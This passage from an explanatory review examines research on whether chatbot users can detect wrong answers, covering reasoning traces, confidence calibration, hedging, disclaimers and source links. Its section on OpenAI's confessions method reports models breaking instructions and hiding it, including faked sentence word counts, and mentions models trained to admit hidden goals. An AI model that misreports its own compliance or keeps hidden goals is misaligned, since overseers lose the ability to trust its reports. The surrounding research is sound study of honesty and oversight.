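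In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`.

The researchers then trained models on such cases to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their own response. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training, and became nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that had read the same conversation. The training did not appear to give them special access to their own workings, since a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well.

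Users would want open-ended explanations, but training models to write them worked less well. On the hint test, the larger of two models named the true cause 68% of the time after training, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On other cases, the explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that often had no effect.

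It may be easier to train a model to admit a fault than to explain one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. During training, a separate score rewards the confession only for honesty, so the model is never penalised for admitting a violation. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences without getting the counts right, then admitted in the confession that it had not complied.

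In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a related method in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also became more willing to admit hidden goals that earlier training had given them.

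Confessions would help Maria only in some cases. OpenAI attributes most of the violations that confessions missed to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model did not detect. A model that copied "55 gallons" from a shop's page would have no evidence that the figure was wrong, so its confession would not report an error. The method was also a proof of concept, and it requested confessions through a system message, which ordinary users cannot send. A later section covers similar problems with agents' reports on finished work.

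### Useful without being faithful

Sarkar suggests that chatbots state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, but still offer arguments for and against their answers. Users mostly want to know whether an output is correct and what to do if it isn't, and a justification can help with the first of these even if it has nothing to do with how the model produced the output. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, for example, benefits more from a description of what the formula does than from an account of the model's activations.

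This defence holds when the user can check the justification. If the chatbot tells Maria that state law allows one 55-gallon barrel, she can look up the law, find the higher limit and reject the answer. The justification was false, but she knew from it what to look up. It would have been less useful had she only judged whether it sounded right, since plausibility is weak evidence of accuracy.

The defence fails when she wants to stop the error from recurring, because the justification points her to the law and not to the shop's page. Asking for the reason again may not help either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can explain the same input differently on different runs.

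A user can still treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it, for instance by turning off web search if the explanation is that a web page caused the behaviour. A cause as strong as the parameter names in Gemma's case would usually show up within a few tries, but a weaker one might not. Karvonen and colleagues needed 30 responses per version to measure the effects reliably.

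## Whether reasoning traces and justifications help readers catch errors

When people can't check a chatbot's answer, they have to judge it by the text that comes with it, such as the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a justification the model writes afterwards. This text often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but a reader might still notice a mistake in it. To test whether readers do, some researchers show people right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. Others plant errors in a trace and ask people to find them.

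### Judging answers without being able to check them

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but could rarely solve problems this hard. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

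The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of these texts:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what many chatbots display
- a one-sided justification, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

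The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The last column shows the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted, which is each group's false trust multiplied by the share of answers it accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | False trust | Wrong and accepted, share of all answers |
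|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 27.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 25.5% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 27.0% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% | 29.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 23.4% |

The paper's figures show that false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. This contradicts its introduction, which says that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. A footnote acknowledges the result and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge.

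The effect of a trace is clearer in the last column. People who saw only the answers accepted about 57 out of 100, including 27 wrong ones. People who also saw the trace accepted about 64, again including 27 wrong ones, so the trace led them to accept about seven more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided justification increased the number of wrong answers accepted, from 27 to 29.

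All four texts widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
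| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are persuasive but not informative, and only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full trace did just as well when measured by the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only text that made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries did both too, by smaller margins. The warning about persuasive but uninformative text fits one-sided justifications best. Kim and colleagues likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

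All these differences are uncertain. The paper's results include no significance tests, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 points between two groups, such as 54% against 47%, about three times in ten.

The effect also depended on how well people knew the problem. Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, but 63.6% when they also saw the trace. Those who said they could not solve the problem did slightly worse than guessing with the answer alone (46.7%). They reached 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 51.2% with the one-sided justification. The paper recommends two-sided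 explanations for people who cannot solve the problem, but they did at least as well with the trace. Each percentage is based on few judgements, because each group's 200 or so were spread over three levels of knowledge.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the traces but 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, even though a different model had written the justifications without seeing the trace. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones, so finding a trace unhelpful was a weak sign that the answer was wrong.

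### Arguments for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation includes an argument against the answer, which is meant to make the reader stop and think before accepting it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which such counter-arguments reduced overreliance compared with explanations that only supported the answer.

The quality of the objections limits how much they can help. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered an exam problem that asked for the value of an integral. The case against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get the sign of one term wrong, but the model had made neither mistake. These objections list general ways to get the problem wrong, and a reader who can't do the calculus can't tell whether they apply to this answer.

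Objections also lead some readers to reject right answers. Readers accepted 67.7% of right answers when given the two-sided explanation and 74.0% when given the one-sided justification. This difference matters more when the model is usually right. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but the model was right 90% of the time instead of 50%. Readers of one-sided justifications would then judge about 71% of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations about 66%. At these acceptance rates, the two-sided explanation would produce more correct judgements only if the model were right less than about 64% of the time.

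With arguments on both sides, readers would still accept fewer wrong answers, about 4.7 in every 100 answers instead of 5.8. Such arguments therefore suit questions where accepting an error does much more harm than doubting a right answer, such as the dose of a medicine. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing counter-arguments only when a user's trust is high, in the hope of reducing overreliance without making people reject as many right answers.

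### Which format makes a mistake easiest to find

Readers are more likely to catch errors when they can check the steps themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that came with the relevant passages. The researchers recruited 50 people in classes at their university and did not screen out those with technical training. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then changed some of the solutions so that each contained one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

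In the error-finding task, each participant read all six versions of one problem, some sound and some flawed, and said which step, if any, contained an error. A false alarm means reporting an error in a sound solution.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
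| Majority answer from five attempts, with one attempt shown | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Decomposition into smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People found errors best with plain steps, on both measures. But 16 people said decomposition best supported critical evaluation, while 10 chose the plan and 6 chose plain steps. Decomposition helped people locate real errors almost as well as plain steps did, but it led to the most false alarms. The plan was the most popular format overall, though by only two votes, but people who read it missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

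Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so every rate is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% false alarms is only a few judgements. Participants also read six versions of the same problem and could compare flawed versions with sound ones, which probably made errors easier to find than they would be for a chatbot user, who normally sees only one version.

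A larger experiment found that readers caught more errors when the reasoning was more structured. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people ten solutions each to school mathematics problems and asked them to judge each one and point to any faulty step. Participants who read ordinary text found 73.5% of the errors, compared with 80.6% for those who clicked through the text one step at a time with the key numbers in colour, 82.5% for those who saw it as lines of simple code, and 85.6% for those who saw a diagram connecting the numbers. The diagram was also the fastest to check, at 58 seconds per problem compared with 65 for ordinary text. The solutions came from a pool of 450 flawed and 50 sound ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often readers see errors in sound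 solutions.

The two results are compatible because "structure" refers to different things in the two studies. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on screen. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. A plan or a template adds text for the reader to check, while colours and a diagram make the same text easier to check.

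A display that separates the steps can also let users correct a particular step. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents an interface that shows the goal, assumptions and result of each step. Users can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. If a step is wrong, they can comment on it, and the model produces a new solution from that point, keeping the earlier steps. This is more precise than objecting to the whole answer in a chat. Participants rated the format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, but the votes in the six-format experiment show that people's opinions of a format may not match how well they find errors with it.

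### Missing steps and agreeable conclusions

A reader can also miss an error because the trace leaves something out. Suppose Maria's chatbot produces this trace: "Colorado allows households to collect rainwater in barrels. A standard barrel holds 55 gallons. You can therefore store 55 gallons." Both premises are true and no sentence looks false, but the reasoning is wrong because it leaves out how many barrels the law allows.

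In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such gaps. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, in which a model judged whether someone's conduct was morally acceptable and explained why. The researchers left some explanations sound and altered others by removing a necessary step or adding a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 online workers saw one explanation, said whether its reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

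| Explanation | Reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people overlooked a missing step. Some of the other 40% were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported errors even in sound explanations. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would not be a failure on their part. The finding still matters because missing steps are common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine unaltered explanations by six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them.

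Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed more were also less likely to report an error, though this correlation was weaker (−0.29). The experiment can't establish that people stop checking once they like the conclusion, because noticing an error may equally lower agreement, and the workers answered the question about errors first. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who had read a sound explanation (3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99).

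The researchers also rewrote the explanations in a hedged tone, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or a confident one, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. Asking people how much they trusted the chatbot would therefore not have revealed that they checked it less well when it sounded confident.

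### Software that marks suspected errors

In these experiments people had to find mistakes unaided, usually in short texts, but real traces can run to more than a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program that checks a trace and marks sentences that may contain errors.

The paper illustrates the method with the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace says that Hubble was launched in 1992, when the correct year is 1990, and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. ReasonDiag works through such a trace as follows:

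1. It splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach."
2. For each remaining sentence, a language model identifies the earlier sentences it depends on. Here the subtraction depends on the launch year.
3. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. If the sources conflict or it finds none, it marks the claim as a suspected error.
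4. It translates each inference into formal logic, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

The user then sees the trace as a row of circles. Red circles mark suspected errors, and red lines connect each one to the later steps that rely on it. The subtraction would get a red outline because it is valid in itself but starts from a wrong year. Clicking on a suspected error shows the web evidence or the premises behind it.

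One user of the program, a mathematics student who knew little about AI, examined a 97-step trace of a calculation. She started at the final answer and followed the red line back to a step where the model had borrowed one from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

Many of ReasonDiag's marks are wrong, however. The researchers had people label the errors in 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it marked contained an error. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found fewer of the errors (66%), but more of its marks were correct (43%). In two traces, ReasonDiag misjudged an early step and then marked many of the steps that depended on it, so fewer than one in ten of its marks were correct.

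The designers accepted the false alarms because they reasoned that checking a short list of possible errors takes less effort than searching a long trace. This works for facts, where the user can read the evidence, but less well for logic, where the user has to decide whether the program or the trace is wrong. One participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a lot of reasoning.

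Sixteen people from a local university, in fields from finance to ocean engineering, used the program ReasonDiag on two reasoning traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. No comparison group read the same traces as plain text, so these ratings do not show whether people found more errors with the program than without it.

Most chatbot users also lack a full trace to feed into such a program. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues report that in March 2026 the chat products of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full trace, while those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary. ReasonDiag can check a summary, but in less detail.

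### When the readers are AI models

Some studies of explanations use AI models as stand-ins for human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgements on plain-language explanations of how a statistical program forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all of the judgements and had also written the explanations.

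The explanations did not significantly improve the raters' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the researchers had corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the raters to identify the unreliable ones. The raters identified 30% of them without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

In another task, reading an explanation raised the model raters' confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. An explanation written for a different week raised it to 3.90, although this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Fluent text alone may therefore be enough to raise a model's confidence. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, but they did not test this. Their results are more directly relevant to developers who use one model to check another's explanations.

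### Why the results differ

These studies probably differ mostly because readers could check the steps in some tasks but not in others. Anyone who can multiply can check a school arithmetic problem line by line, and people reading plain steps found between 73.5% and 95.5% of the errors planted in easy tasks. Few of the high-school graduates could check the steps of the exam problems, and the group rejected only 46% of the wrong answers when shown the full trace. Most had to judge the reasoning by how it sounded, and a model can write convincing reasoning for a wrong answer. The moral scenarios were also hard to check, because readers had no agreed answer to compare the verdict with.

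The studies also set different tasks. Finding a faulty step is easier when researchers have planted exactly one and asked the reader to look for it. The errors in the exam answers were the model's own, and a trace that leads to a wrong answer may contain several mistakes, or one that only a specialist would recognise. In ordinary use nobody asks the reader to look for errors, so people probably catch fewer than in any of these experiments.

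In both tests, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it helped them catch errors. They preferred the plan, even though they missed many of the errors planted in it, and they found the one-sided justification most helpful, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. A developer who chooses a format by asking users what they like could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

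## Confidence statements, sources and contradictions as warning signs

Someone who can't follow the steps behind an answer needs another sign that it may be wrong. When Maria reads that she can store 55 gallons, it would help her to know how likely that figure is to be correct. A link to the page the figure came from might also help, as might a second sentence that contradicts the first.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence value

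A model already calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so the method that needs the least extra computation is to read these probabilities. If "55" has a probability of 60% and "110" a probability of 25% where the figure belongs, the model's confidence in "55" is 60%. This works best for answers of a single letter or number, because the probability of a longer answer can be split among many wordings. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its full answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability of the word "true" is used as the confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that these probabilities are usually unavailable for commercial models.

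Another method is to repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) generate several extra replies and have a second model check whether each one contradicts the original sentence. If three of ten extra replies contradict "You can store up to 55 gallons", the confidence in that sentence is 70%. Maria could do a rough version of this by asking again in a few new chats, but every extra reply takes time and computing power. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because if every search finds the same shop's page, all ten replies may repeat its wrong figure.

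The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It may reply "90%" or "fairly sure". Anyone can do this, although Tao and colleagues note that people don't normally phrase their questions that way. But the number the model gives may not match the probabilities it assigns to the words in its answer.

### Calibration and its formula

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

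ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number of answers, *a* the share of the group that is correct and *c* the group's average confidence. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 10 points |
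| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 12 points, or 0.12. The average stated confidence is 76% and 68 answers are correct, so the model is overconfident by 8 points on average. The ECE is larger because the underconfidence in the last row adds to it instead of offsetting the overconfidence in the first.

A low ECE does not make a confidence value useful. If the model gave 68% for each of these answers, its ECE would be zero, but Maria could not tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with a score called AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

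Tao and colleagues compared several methods on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used three sets of factual questions, and the table gives the results for two, SimpleQA and PopQA. To include hedging words such as "probably" in the comparison, they trained a small model to convert them into numbers that match people's ratings.

| Source of the confidence value | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUC |
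|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Asking for a number | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hedging words, after an instruction to hedge | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Agreement among repeated answers was the best calibrated measure on all three sets, though an ECE of 0.34 is still poor. The confidence figures the model gave when asked were far from its actual accuracy, but they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A user who sees "95%" on one answer and "70%" on another should probably check the second one first, but shouldn't take either figure as the actual chance that the answer is right.

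### Models are too sure of their own answers

Language models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions.

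To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, according to US life tables, was 9.6%. Models therefore overstate their confidence most on hard questions, where users most need a warning. Across all versions of this task, the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150, so newer models may be better calibrated than these averages suggest.

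Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the word probabilities of six downloadable models before and after this training. The average expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.06 to 0.22.

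They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of its four possible answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence given as a percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. On a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

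Maria could use this by opening a new chat, pasting in her question with the answer "55 gallons", and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. She should not say she believes it, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The researchers' wording was neutral, but it changed slightly between the two conditions, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain part of the difference.

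Even then the models remained too confident. Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, it totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Do hedging words mean anything?

Chatbots seldom give percentages unprompted, but they do write "I think" and "it is likely". A model might use such phrases differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence containing a given phrase, they measured how much the model's repeated answers to the same question agreed, then averaged the results for that phrase. If the average for "I think" was 75%, they treated 75% as the meaning of "I think" for that model on those questions.

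These meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions, with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. Different phrases also had similar values, so "possibly" and "probably" often marked nearly the same level of confidence.

Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across different sets of questions, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When the researchers removed those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A user can therefore probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

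All of these models had an instruction to hedge when uncertain, which ordinary chats may lack. Tao and colleagues found that adding such an instruction reduced the ECE of GPT-5 mini's wording on SimpleQA from 0.48 to 0.34. Maria could save a similar instruction in her settings, but it would make the model's wording only somewhat more reliable.

### What people think the model knows

A well-calibrated model helps readers only if they can tell how confident it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' word probabilities with people's judgements of the same answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 (an older Google model) or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

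The models' word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. People's estimates were also less well calibrated, a difference the paper calls the calibration gap, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People's high estimates would have been less mistaken with a more typical mix.

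In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with the stated certainty, but also with length. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than bare statements of about nine words. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

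Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's word probabilities. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation with existing data, so a product that adjusted its wording might work less well.

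People did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately in this selection, though. They were better at telling which answers to doubt, but had little knowledge of their own for choosing better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overrode the model, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. A confidence warning is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up.

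### Highlights and disclaimers

Interfaces can also warn users visually or with a standard notice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such measures on 400 US adults recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw one of these versions:

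- **Disclaimer:** a sentence at the end reminded the user to verify the information.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** words with a probability below about 61% appeared in pink, and those below about 37% in red.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so the user had to work it out.

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers made people reject significantly more of the wrong advice. People also accepted less of the correct advice, though not significantly less. Only the disclaimer reduced both mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. On the jar task, none of the three significantly improved appropriate reliance. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full, and implicit answers made them more likely to ignore both good and bad advice.

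The main measure in this study was the rate at which people accepted correct advice divided by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. This ratio can improve when people just become more suspicious. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of correct advice from 60% to 50% and of wrong advice from 40% to 30%. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67, although people are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If the model is right 90% of the time, they now judge 52% of its advice correctly, down from 60%.

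The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it gave no sign of which was which. It can only have worked by making people check the advice. That would explain why it helped with logic questions, which people could reread, but not with jars, where most of the beans were hidden. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. ChatGPT already shows users a permanent notice that it can make mistakes.

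Highlighting has a different weakness, because a word can have a low probability merely when other wordings were possible. In "You can store up to 55 gallons", the software might mark "store" because "keep" was almost as likely, and leave "55" unmarked even though it is wrong. The researchers told participants that the coloured words were uncertain, but not how the software chose them.

### Links to sources

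Links let users check an answer without relying on the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Half of them had technical knowledge of language models. ChatGPT's first answer was correct in 34 of 48 attempts, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in 9 of those.

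Participants then tried the questions again, this time with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step" or a request for sources. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-ups made people surer of their answers more often than they changed them. Sources were more useful. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times and kept ChatGPT's wrong answer four times. One participant learned from a source that ChatGPT had used the wrong size for a Go board, which made a calculation that looked sound incorrect.

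The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they fixed their analysis plan before collecting data. Each of 308 US adults answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. Theta's answer was right half the time. It came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

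| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The effect of each aid therefore matters more than the absolute rates. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

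At these acceptance rates, however, people shown both would judge more answers correctly than people shown sources alone if the chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would judge about 74% of answers correctly with both and 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Participants opened links in 26% of the cases where they were available, compared with 64% in the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who opened a link also took about twice as long over each question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open links.

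Links also affected people who did not read them. Sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Twenty-nine people wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no links. The researchers had assigned the links at random, so a missing link was not evidence of an error.

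### Contradictions

People in the think-aloud study also became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. It told one participant that Tesla had introduced its first car in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. Researchers count such contradictions when they measure agreement among repeated answers, but users can notice them without special software.

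Contradictions also occurred within single replies in the larger experiment. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted these contradictions. Those three questions may also have differed in other ways, such as being easier to doubt. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether one also makes people reject correct answers. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its explanation contradicted, even though the explanations were under 180 words and needed no special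 knowledge.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, present a program that compares an answer with its sources claim by claim. It was built for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers, and it works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each paper into separate claims. The program then finds sentences in the paper that are similar enough to serve as evidence for each claim.
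2. When the chatbot answers a question, the model splits the answer into claims in the same way.
3. The program selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and the model pairs each answer claim with a paper claim that means the same thing.

The user can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence. Claims from the source papers appear in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. Unlike a link, this display can reveal omissions. The matching is imperfect. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the program found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

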